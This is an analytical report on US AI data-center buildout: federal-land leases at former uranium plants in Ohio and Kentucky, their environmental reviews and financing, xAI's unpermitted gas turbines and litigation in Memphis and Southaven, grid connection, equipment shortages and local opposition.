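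Camacho and colleagues cite projections that households would save only $50 to $78 a year on electricity, and not until 2040. They also point to a scenario in the most favorable modeling in which the law leaves carbon emissions about where they are today, and they object that the modeling assumes higher exports of liquefied natural gas but leaves out the resulting emissions. The bill's sponsors probably valued the rule on grid costs more than the distant household savings because the public was worried about data centers' effect on electricity bills.

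Congress held no hearing on the bill, and no committee amended it or wrote a report. According to Camacho and colleagues, the public and 575 tribal nations had about two days to read a 494-page revision before a key Senate vote on November 9. Courts often use hearings and committee reports to interpret unclear wording, so their absence could lead to some of the litigation that supporters wanted to avoid.

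Agencies also need staff to carry out the changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorize and then appropriate enough money to restore agencies' capacity. BAAJA has a subtitle on hiring and retention, but agencies need appropriations to pay the people they hire. In the first half of 2027, they will have to rewrite their NEPA procedures while still reviewing projects, possibly under a stopgap budget that excludes new programs.

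## AI campuses on federal land

BAAJA most helps data centers on federal land, where the US government has been trying to attract developers since January 2025. Agencies act as landlords and offer sites, and companies pay for what they build there.

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites on federal land for large AI data centers and lease them through competitions. Construction was to start by January 2026, and the sites were to be fully running by the end of 2027. Developers had to add enough clean power to match the electricity they used. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318. He kept the idea of leasing federal land but dropped the clean power requirement.

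The Department of Energy published a list of 16 possible sites in April 2025, according to w.media's *US government picks Savannah River Site for 1 GW AI data center* (2026). In July it chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Its first big deal was at another site from the list, Portsmouth in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

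| Site | Land | Developer | Planned size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 189 federal acres, plus private land next door | SB Energy | 10 GW | grading under way, no foundations (November 2026) |
| Paducah | 973 federal acres cleared for leasing | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | developer chosen, final contracts still to come (July 2026) |
| Savannah River | part of the federal site | Amentum | 1 GW | lease under negotiation (July 2026) |
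| Oak Ridge | 245 federal acres in two parcels | none | none | proposals turned down for now (August 2026) |

The department invited proposals for its Idaho site in autumn 2025, but by August 2026 it was concentrating on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, so Idaho is probably well behind both.

### Portsmouth, Ohio

The Portsmouth plant, near Piketon, enriched uranium for weapons and power reactors for decades. On March 20, 2026, the energy and commerce secretaries broke ground there for a 10 GW campus. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) calls it the world's largest AI data center and says the first phase will cover 189 acres of the federal site. The developer, SB Energy, is a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank.

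Ten weeks later, SB Energy asked Ohio for permission to build a 10 GW complex on private farmland beside the federal site. A spokesperson told the local public broadcaster WOUB that a single 10 GW complex would span both sites and that the company had not decided how to divide it (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). In a separate application for fast-track federal permitting (*Portsmouth Data Center*), the company described about 2,700 acres of private land and requested no permitting help from the Department of Energy.

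The company has since reduced the private area in its state application from 1,016 acres to less than 500. It says separate applications will cover other parts of the complex. Although the ceremony was held on federal land, it is still unclear how much of the complex will be built there.

OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment, according to *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a statement from SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. Who will own the chips is less clear, though OpenAI or investors buying on its behalf seem most likely. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and networks for 8 GW would cost about $208 billion.

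Nvidia is also doing much of what a government financier might have done. According to SiliconANGLE, it will guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW, and OpenAI must find another guarantor for the rest if Nvidia declines to cover it. The guarantee pays out if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay, and it shrinks over 20 years. SB Energy had earned only $2 million from data centers in nine months, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, a financial newsletter that examined the company's stock market filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Lenders would probably not finance a campus of this size on that record alone.

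SB Energy's filings describe 9.2 GW of gas generation that would have yet another owner, a company jointly owned by the US Department of Commerce and an arm of Japan's state export bank. A SoftBank affiliate would run the plants. In March, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) described $33.3 billion of Japanese money for them as part of a trade agreement. That is $3.6 billion per gigawatt, which would add about 11 percent to the cost of the $31.7 billion site in the earlier example.

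But Cape Fear Advisors reports that in November SB Energy still described the plants as neither financed nor built, and said it had no agreement with any government body on funding or owning them. Ohio's siting board has scheduled hearings on one 1.77 GW gas plant for December and January. By mid-November, a 5 GW plant still had no formal application, and nobody had applied to build the pipeline. In March, the department said SB Energy had already secured equipment with long delivery times. On November 10, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to give up some of its power equipment reservations, though SB Energy says it still has access to enough turbines.

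The first phase depends much less on these plants. It needs 800 MW, mainly from the existing grid, and OpenAI expects it to be ready in 2028, according to Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. SB Energy told WOUB in mid-November that grading was beginning and that first-phase construction would start before the end of the year. Abilene's first buildings took 16 months from land clearing, so 2028 is a reasonable date. The plan for the full campus is much more ambitious. OpenAI expects all 8 GW of computing power, nearly ten times Abilene's, by 2032.

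### What the government gets for the land

The announcements for Portsmouth mention no rent. The department is leasing the land under the Hall Amendment, which covers property it no longer needs at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. The law allows below-market rent and payment in kind. It also limits a lease to ten years unless the energy secretary finds that a longer renewal option serves national security or the public interest. SB Energy would need such an option to match OpenAI's 20-year lease on any buildings that stand on federal land.

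In return, SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup of the site, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026). It will also pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations, which it is building with the utility AEP Ohio. It has put $40 million into a community fund, and OpenAI later promised another $40 million.

The government has little control over the computers. The department says the campus "could" support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but the announcements mention no reserved computing time. By comparison, the department has half of the Lux supercomputer's time at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for its Genesis program.

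Local governments have bargained for cash. Draft terms from Pike County (2026) would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for up to $1.5 billion in payments, mostly to the county, townships and schools. The total assumes 17 buildings:

```
early payments, 2026 to 2029               = $120 million
17 buildings x $5.41 million x 15 years    = $1,380 million
total                                      = $1,500 million
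```

If SB Energy built only two, the total would be about $280 million. The early payments are due even if no building is running, which gives the county some protection if most of the campus is never built.

### Paducah, Kentucky

On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy announced a $100 billion campus at its former uranium plant in Paducah. The investment firm Brookfield would lease the land and build, finance and operate the data center. NextEra Energy, a large power company, would build and own up to 2 GW of gas plants and 2.6 GW of batteries. Two local electric cooperatives would deliver the power. The department keeps ownership of the land, and private investors pay for the project, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

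In July, the companies still had to negotiate and sign the main contracts, according to NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator also had to approve the power agreement, and Brookfield had not named a tenant or a chip supplier. The companies expected to finish in 2032, a year later than the department expected.

The $100 billion figure seems high for a campus of this size. At Epoch AI's rate, 1.2 GW of computing power would cost about $46 billion, and 2 GW of gas plants at Portsmouth's price would add $7 billion. Batteries, grid works and replacement chips could account for some of the rest. The figure may also include money for other places, since Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, described Paducah as the "seed" of a plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure.

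Power could be a serious problem in the early years. The project partners' fact sheet, Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), gives 2028 as the earliest start date for the data center and batteries, and 2032 for the gas plants. Because batteries only store electricity, the campus will have to draw on the existing grid until the gas plants open. Big Rivers, the cooperative that would supply it, has only 1,114 MW of capacity for all its customers, and the campus could eventually need 1,800 MW. The campus will probably have to open slowly, or Big Rivers will have to buy a lot of power from elsewhere.

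### How the leases passed environmental review

The department used categorical exclusions, the shortest kind of NEPA review, to approve leasing federal land for a gigawatt of computing, even though a lease of that size seems an obvious case for a full environmental impact statement.

| Date | Land |
|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | 189 acres at Portsmouth |
| April 29, 2026 | 188 acres at Paducah (Parcel C) |
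| May 4, 2026 | 785 acres at Paducah (Parcel B) |

The determinations are very short. The Department of Energy's *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel C)* (2026) applies an exclusion for property transfers to 188 acres and does not mention a data center or a power plant. The department's *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel B)* (2026) describes the larger parcel in much the same way. The department issued both almost three months before it announced Brookfield as the developer.

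This looks open to challenge because the exclusion for property transfers covers a lease only if the likely use of the land would not significantly change its environmental effects. The department had been asking companies for AI data center proposals at Paducah since November 2025, so it could hardly argue that this use was unforeseeable.

The Department of Energy's best defense is that signing a lease does not yet authorize construction. During the first phase of the Portsmouth lease, the company studies the land and works out whether it can build there. The department's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) gives those studies their own categorical exclusion, and an official certifies on the form that the department has not split up a larger project to avoid review. If the department later approves construction with another exclusion, opponents will have a stronger argument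 that it did split up the project to avoid review.

Opponents may have difficulty bringing this argument to court. BAAJA's 150-day limit for lawsuits has passed for all three exclusions, though opponents might still have time if the courts count from the signing of a lease. Even if they sued in time and won, the ruling would not stop the work.

At Portsmouth, the more thorough review covers the private land. SB Energy wants to fill streams and wetlands there, which requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and therefore a NEPA review. The Corps is preparing an environmental assessment for two data center buildings. It expects to finish all the reviews and permits by January 29, 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026). That would be eight months after SB Energy applied, compared with 30 months for a typical environmental impact statement. The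 two buildings would draw about 1.2 GW, based on an average of 17 buildings for 10 GW.

SB Energy might have avoided this review too. One layout in its state application used clusters of smaller buildings and left the streams and wetlands alone, while another had fewer, much larger buildings. The company had no preference between the two and said it would settle the design during permitting.

The review has already changed the project. In September the Corps needed more time because SB Energy had redrawn the project's boundaries to avoid a cultural site. Federal officials said the change greatly reduced the harm to sensitive places. Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, could not find out what the cultural site was. SB Energy told him it had several reasons for dropping the land, including that it wanted to keep the development in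 one piece.

The power supply could still trigger more federal reviews. The department's plans for Portsmouth include an interstate gas pipeline, which needs federal approval. If the Commerce Department becomes part owner of the gas plants, it will also be hard to argue that the government has no control over them. At Paducah, the partners expect to build the power plants near the federal site but have not chosen locations, according to Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Building them on private land could avoid a federal review of the project's most polluting part.

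### Contaminated land

Uranium enrichment left radioactive and chemical waste at both sites. The department expects to finish cleaning up Paducah in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, and a large plume of contamination remains in the groundwater, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). At Portsmouth, cleanup will continue into the 2030s. WOUB could not establish how much of that site was ready for construction.

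A builder can lease part of a site that is not fully clean, but someone has to show that the leased part is safe. Before leasing land under the Hall Amendment, the department must consult federal or state environmental officials about the land's condition. Portsmouth's lessee must also complete its own assessment of all 189 acres. Federal rules let the department protect a lessee against claims over contamination the government left behind. Lenders will probably want that protection, but it leaves taxpayers with the risk.

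Old industrial land has to be studied and cleared, which may be partly why SB Energy took options on farmland. But a company that pays to speed up the cleanup gives the department money it could not easily get from Congress. That may be the most useful part of the deal for the government, though the fact sheet gives neither an amount nor a deadline.

### Savannah River and Oak Ridge

In July 2026 the Department of Energy picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center at Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration ran the competition. Under its terms, the government provides little beyond the land, and the lessee must finance, permit, build, own, operate and eventually dismantle both the data center and its power supply.

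Oak Ridge shows that the government may invite proposals from developers and then turn them down. In October 2025 the Department of Energy offered two parcels there, of 95 and 150 acres, and attached a draft lease to its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025). The larger parcel included 83 acres of the former K-25 plant that now belong to a national historical park. Companies submitted proposals by the December deadline. In August 2026 department spokesperson Ben Williams said it was rejecting them for now to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

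Williams gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. If the department cannot negotiate several leases at once, state capacity is limited even in the least demanding role the government could take. The parcels were also small, together covering about a fifth of the area of Amazon's New Carlisle site.

### Military bases and public land in the West

Executive Order 14318 extended the search to military bases and to land under the Interior Department. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases, most of it at Edwards in the California desert. One of the other bases, Davis-Monthan, is in Tucson, Arizona, where the city council had voted against a large data center project two months earlier. The military can lease land it does not currently need, normally for at least its market value, and can accept payment in kind, which might include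 backup power or new utility lines.

Interior has far more land. Its Bureau of Land Management oversees about 245 million acres, mostly in the western states and Alaska. There is usually enough room for a campus, but much of the land is far from water, gas pipelines and large power lines. The bureau must also manage it for several uses, including grazing, wildlife and recreation. A fenced campus excludes those uses, which is a stronger objection on open range than at a former uranium plant.

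### What federal land solves

The Department of Energy says that leasing federal land helps to "fast-track development". The old uranium plants used enormous amounts of electricity and left behind transmission lines, water systems and roads that data centers can use. SB Energy says in its filings that the grid near Piketon has spare capacity partly because the old plant closed. But a data center on neighboring farmland can use the same lines, so SB Energy did not need a federal lease to get this advantage.

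The size of these federal sites has been less of an advantage than it appears on a map. The first lease at Portsmouth covers 5 percent of the site's roughly 3,700 acres, and SB Energy has been looking for most of its land elsewhere. Paducah seems to have enough land, because the Department of Energy has cleared 973 acres for leasing and the data center needs about 600.

Federal ownership mainly weakens local control. Cities and counties generally cannot apply their zoning rules to federal activities on federal land, though it is less clear how far that protection extends to a private tenant. The property may also be exempt from some local taxes. Officials want to speed up AI development and overcome growing local opposition, according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

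A developer that leases federal land still has to find turbines, chips and a tenant that can pay. Portsmouth's developer depends on Nvidia for a guarantee and on foreign money for its power plants, and the Paducah campus will depend on a small cooperative's grid for its first years. Biden's order called for full operation by the end of 2027, but the first computers at the earliest of the new campuses are now expected in 2028.

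### Objections from residents and environmental groups

Residents of southeast Ohio worry about electricity, water, pollution from backup generators and the effect of huge buildings on rural landscapes. WOUB counted at least nine data centers proposed for the region in a year. Its reporter thought the old uranium plant had an advantage because people nearby had lived beside heavy industry for decades, but that advantage shrinks as the project moves onto farmland.

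Both counties surrounding Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, although these do not apply inside the city. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group based in Knoxville, wants an 18-month pause nationwide to give governments time to write rules on pollution, cost and transparency.

The developers have answered some of these concerns. Both plan to use cooling systems that reuse water. The Paducah partners expect the data center and gas plants together to use less than five million gallons a day, compared with the 30 million the uranium plant was designed for. Both developers have also promised to pay for the power equipment they need. They did so under a White House pledge that Tamborrino (2026) describes as nonbinding in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*. BAAJA has since made the part of that promise that covers transmission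 a legal requirement.

The gas plants are harder to defend on environmental grounds. If Portsmouth's 9.2 GW of gas plants were efficient and ran 70 percent of the time, they would emit roughly 20 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Biden's order would have required clean power to match the campus's electricity use. The department responds that surplus electricity from the new plants will lower prices for everyone else, but that depends on the plants opening on time and the data centers not using all the power.

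## xAI in Memphis: air permits, grid power and local consent

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has been running AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, since July 2024, while none of the campuses planned for leased federal land is operating yet. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in 2026 and runs it as SpaceXAI. Because xAI built on private land, it did not need a federal lease or the NEPA review that can come with one. However, it ran dozens of gas turbines without the air pollution permits it needed.

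### An empty factory, then a second site

xAI looked for a vacant factory after hearing that a new data center could take up to two years, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. It chose a former Electrolux appliance plant in South Memphis, in an industrial park that already had power lines. Installing 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs there took 122 days, according to measuredai's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Based on the server figures Berg and Ho used, those chips would draw about 140 MW with cooling, roughly as much as one building at Abilene, where the first buildings took 16 months from bare land.

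The factory saved construction time, but the grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. More than 30 of them ran for over a year before the county issued a permit, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. In early 2025 the company applied to install 15 permanent turbines. Four months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, flew over the site and counted 35 turbines. The group threatened to sue, and in July the Shelby County Health Department approved the 15 permanent turbines.

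The company then repeated the method at Colossus 2, a much larger site in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis. The site's main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The dates below come mainly from Scientific American, Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026), and Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

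| Date | Data center and power | Permits and courts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys land for Colossus 2 | |
| July 2025 | | Mississippi tells xAI that the trailer-mounted turbines need no permit |
| August 2025 | first 18 turbines arrive | |
| December 2025 | 27 turbines, at least 495 MW | |
| January 2026 | Musk announces that Colossus 2 is operating | the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says temporary turbines may need permits |
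| March 2026 | | Mississippi permits 41 permanent turbines, about 1,200 MW |
| April 2026 | | the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sues |
| July 2026 | 69 temporary turbines, about 1,775 MW | Mississippi sets dates for retiring them, the last in July 2027 |
| August 2026 | first temporary turbines due to retire | the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) approves more grid power |
| October 2026 | | a federal judge refuses to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit |
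| November 2026 | | Mississippi's permit board upholds the permit for the 41 turbines |
| December 2026 | TVA announces that Colossus 2 is on its grid | |

In January, Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, in a post cited in an Earthjustice legal notice. That was probably premature, because the 27 turbines could produce about 495 MW and Memphis's city utility was supplying less than 160 MW to both Colossus sites combined as late as August, for a total of about 655 MW at most.

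In late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that the site's computing power equaled about 1.5 million H100s, nearly 15 times that of the first installation in the old factory. Growth may slow, however. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that Musk has put the data centers under a new team of rocket engineers, who work very differently from their predecessors.

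### How an air permit works

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction starts on a major new source of air pollution. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under federal rules. A source is major if it could emit more than a set amount of one pollutant, usually 100 or 250 tons a year depending on the type of plant. The calculation normally assumes that the plant runs at full capacity all year, unless its permit sets a lower limit.

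The applicant estimates its emissions and proposes pollution controls. The agency decides which controls are the best available for that type of plant, taking cost into account. The applicant also has to show, usually with computer models, that the plant will not push pollution in the surrounding air over federal limits. The agency publishes a draft permit, takes comments and must decide within a year of receiving a complete application. The rules are stricter where the EPA has formally found that the air fails a federal standard. In those areas, the plant must match the lowest achievable emissions whatever the cost, and its owner must pay for offsets, which are emissions cuts at other polluters nearby.

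Mississippi took more than seven months to review the 41 permanent turbines, according to *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, a statement xAI published under the name SpaceXSI. That is about a quarter of the 30 months a federal agency typically takes to complete an environmental impact statement. But at the earlier estimate of about $5.5 billion in lost value for each year a gigawatt-scale site is late, a seven-month delay would cost about $3 billion. xAI avoided that cost by starting the temporary turbines first.

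### The dispute over "temporary" turbines

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no permits for the temporary turbines because they were "mobile" (they sat on trailers) and "temporary" (each would stay for less than 12 months). The regulator relied on a federal exemption for portable "nonroad engines". The Southern Environmental Law Center, which together with Earthjustice represents the NAACP, argues that the exemption is for much smaller generators, and that the federal definition of a stationary turbine includes one mounted on a vehicle.

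The two sides also disagree about whether to count the turbines separately or as one power plant. The NAACP's complaint (2026) covers 27 turbines, which together could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about 63 tons per turbine, below both thresholds for a major source, but the total is almost seven times the higher threshold.

The regulator did not limit the number of turbines or require xAI to report new ones. In January, the EPA said that temporary turbines above federal emissions thresholds might still need permits, but xAI kept running them. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) included images of them in February. Rozier writes that when the count reached 46 in May, the regulator said only that it was "evaluating the situation".

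The 12-month limit was also flexible. On July 30, just before the first turbines reached it, the state agreed to let 13 turbines stay longer, three of them by up to five months. In return, the company accepted fixed retirement dates for all 69.

On October 30, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the Southaven plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She found that the state had told xAI it needed no permit, but that the state's view does not bind a federal court. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not order xAI to shut down the turbines, most of which may be gone before the court reaches a final judgment.

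Possible fines are small compared with revenue from the two Colossus sites. The NAACP wants up to $124,426 a day for each violation. SpaceX has disclosed that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing at the sites, or about $41 million a day. Even if the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $8.6 million a day, about a fifth of that revenue. A company that expects only fines has good reason to start before it has permits. A court order to stop would be a much bigger threat, and the NAACP asked for one in May.

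The NAACP also appealed the permit for the permanent plant, arguing that the Memphis area fails federal smog standards and that Mississippi's own rules therefore required offsets. The permit board rejected the appeal after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* describes the regulator as ruling in its own favor.

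### What the permit changes, and what people are breathing

The permanent plant should be considerably cleaner for its size than the temporary fleet. The first estimate below, from Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), probably covers that entire fleet. The second is from the company's permit application, as reported in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

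```
                        capacity    potential emissions per year            per MW
69 temporary turbines   1,775 MW    over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides      2.8 tons
41 permanent turbines   1,200 MW    over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants   1.1 tons
```

The permanent plant would therefore emit at least 60 percent less per megawatt than the temporary turbines, even though its figure includes more pollutants. Both figures are estimates of what the plants could emit. The company says it is fitting the temporary turbines with selective catalytic reduction, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, so their actual emissions may be lower. The permanent plant could still emit more than six million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

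There is much less evidence about the air people breathe. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, installed three monitors at her home. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found that fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. That would be extraordinary for an American suburb, so someone should check it with regulatory-grade instruments. The monitors also could not measure how much of the pollution came from the turbines. The company says monitoring shows that local air is at least as clean as EPA standards require, but its statement includes no readings.

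The health concern is reasonable even without a local study of illness. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. A residents' coalition says at least ten schools are within two miles of the plant. The American Lung Association gave both counties failing grades for ozone between 2022 and 2024. The area therefore already had an ozone problem, but the grades don't show that xAI caused it, because they cover years before the Southaven turbines arrived.

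Residents can hear the plant themselves. An acoustics firm estimated in March that its low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb. Logsdon and other residents have filed a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

### Overriding an air permit

If the federal government owned a data center and its power plant, the president could exempt the plant from some air pollution rules, an option xAI did not have. Section 118 of the Clean Air Act holds federal facilities to the same rules as private ones, but it allows renewable one-year exemptions for a federal agency's plant if that is in the "paramount interest" of the country. An exemption can't waive the national emission standards for new turbines. It also covers only plants that belong to the government, so a private developer leasing federal land, as at Portsmouth or Paducah,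 would still need its state permit.

The Trump administration has also tried to protect xAI's private plant from a lawsuit. In June, the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Pentagon disclosed it had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

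On October 19 the court let the department join the case but found that the Clean Air Act does not let the government end a citizen's lawsuit on its own. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it does have that right (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). If it eventually wins on appeal, a president could shield any favored private site from such lawsuits. Until then, doing so would require Congress to change the law.

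An exemption would do serious political damage to whoever approved it. More than 300 people came to Mississippi's public hearing on the permanent turbines, and every speaker opposed them. The state could approve the permit anyway because the governor supported the project. A president who exempted a federal plant would be solely responsible for its exhaust and would have to renew the exemption every year.

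### Connecting a gigawatt to the grid

To connect a data center, a developer applies to the local utility, states how much power it needs and when, and usually pays a deposit. Engineers first study the effect of the new load by simulating the grid, including what would happen if a major line or power plant failed. In a second study, they specify the new lines, transformers and switches needed, with a cost and a schedule. The two sides then sign an agreement, and construction begins. If another large customer joins or drops out, the utility may have to redo the studies.

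Speculative requests make this worse, because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. A utility that builds for every request risks leaving other customers to pay for unused equipment. The Congressional Research Service reports that PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, had inquiries for more than 60 GW of data centers, of which about 13 GW were in advanced planning. If all 13 GW were built, PPL expected its area to be 6 GW short of generation within five or six years.

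Colossus 2 got its large grid connection about 20 months after xAI bought the land. TVA's board approved a supply of more than 100 MW on August 20, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), and TVA has since announced the connection, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026). Musk says the 500-kilovolt link will supply almost another gigawatt, but TVA's board did not disclose the total it approved.

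The temporary turbines therefore gave xAI about 16 months of operation before the connection. The company still plans to use its own gas plant as the main source and take a growing share from the grid. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, in a July satellite image of xAI's Memphis hub. Batteries can cover short gaps and sudden swings in demand, but they don't generate electricity.

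SpaceXAI is building the lines and transformers for the TVA connection itself and will pay TVA's new rate for data centers above 5 MW, which is 10 percent higher than before. This fits the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026 and xAI signed. Signatories promise to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and to cover the cost of related grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary, except for the transmission costs that BAAJA now covers. It also encourages developers to build their own power plants, the approach that led to the dispute in Southaven.

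In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC, the federal energy regulator, set the rules for connecting users above 20 MW directly to interstate transmission lines. Users would pay for the upgrades they need. Those that brought their own power, or agreed to reduce their use in a shortage, would have their connection requests studied faster. The main legal difficulty is that FERC regulates transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate sales to customers. A federal rule could speed up the studies without adding power plants or securing routes for new lines.

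States have begun to set their own conditions. A 2025 Texas law requires large data centers to join programs that cut demand when power is tight, and to accept being disconnected first in a shortage. A government site that needed to train a model without interruption would have to negotiate exceptions to such rules or supply its own power.

A government builder would have the most influence in TVA's territory. The president appoints TVA's directors, and President Trump removed several of them in 2025. A president could therefore press TVA to serve a federal AI site first, much as it served Oak Ridge in the 1940s. But TVA's existing customers include Memphis, and households would blame the White House for any shortages or higher bills. Elsewhere, most utilities are private companies under state regulation. A federal agency could pay them for faster work or supply its own power, but it generally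 could not order a state commission to give its site priority.

### Turbines and transformers

Equipment held up the permanent plant in Southaven more than the permit did. Mississippi approved the plant in March 2026, but at least 27 of its 41 turbines were still under construction in July. The company cited supply chain delays when it asked to keep some of the temporary turbines longer.

Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines. By 2025, a buyer without a reservation could expect to wait until around the end of the decade for one. Large power transformers typically took two to three years to arrive. Small portable turbines are much easier to get, because companies rent them out and move them between sites. But for the same output, they can burn about 50 percent more gas than a combined-cycle plant, which uses its waste heat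 to generate more electricity. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, criticizes the Southaven plant for this inefficiency.

The federal government could use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to move ahead in the queue for equipment. This power is legally stronger than anything it could use against a state utility commission, and the public would notice it less at first. Later, a utility that needed a transformer after a storm, or a power plant for a growing city, would find its order delayed by a year. Priority orders also would not increase the number of turbines that factories can make. To do that, the government would have to finance new production lines or promise to buy their output, and manufacturers would want some assurance that demand will last.

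SpaceXAI is competing for the same equipment. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that the company has 3.6 GW of data centers under construction and plans about 13 GW in 2027. They consider the 2027 plan possible and have identified more than 9 GW of it. A federal project that took SpaceXAI's place in the equipment queue would delay a company the Pentagon has called important to national security.

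### Local opposition

Heatmap News found in an October 2026 poll that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. It also reports fights over data centers in hundreds of towns and says the issue dominated the midterm elections. People are probably more likely to oppose a hypothetical project in a poll than to vote against a real one that brings tax revenue, but that less easily explains the 29-point rise in a year.

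Local governments can refuse to rezone land, deny a building permit or pause all new projects. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its moratorium through September 30, 2026. In August the Memphis City Council gave initial approval to a temporary pause, two years after Colossus 1 opened. A moratorium on new projects usually does not apply to existing ones, so a developer that moves fast may avoid it.

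States have been slower to act. At least 15 have considered restrictions or pauses, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, and about half of those proposals have failed. Maine legislators approved an 18-month moratorium in spring 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Scientific American. In July, New York became the first state to pause new large data centers, through an executive order from Governor Kathy Hochul.

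xAI met little of this resistance early on. It put Colossus 1 in an existing factory on industrial land, and it kept its plans quiet. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the company revealed its project there. He now advises other cities to keep data centers far from homes and to check their zoning before they invite a company in.

Local leaders also had strong financial reasons to say yes. Mississippi's governor calls the Southaven expansion, worth more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in state history. The mayor expected it to bring about $60 million in additional revenue to the city, county and schools, with the city's share in 2028 equal to nearly a quarter of its main operating budget. He also said it could bring more than 100 jobs, though even several hundred would be few for that much investment. People who live beside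 the plant share the tax money with the whole city but bear most of the noise and exhaust.

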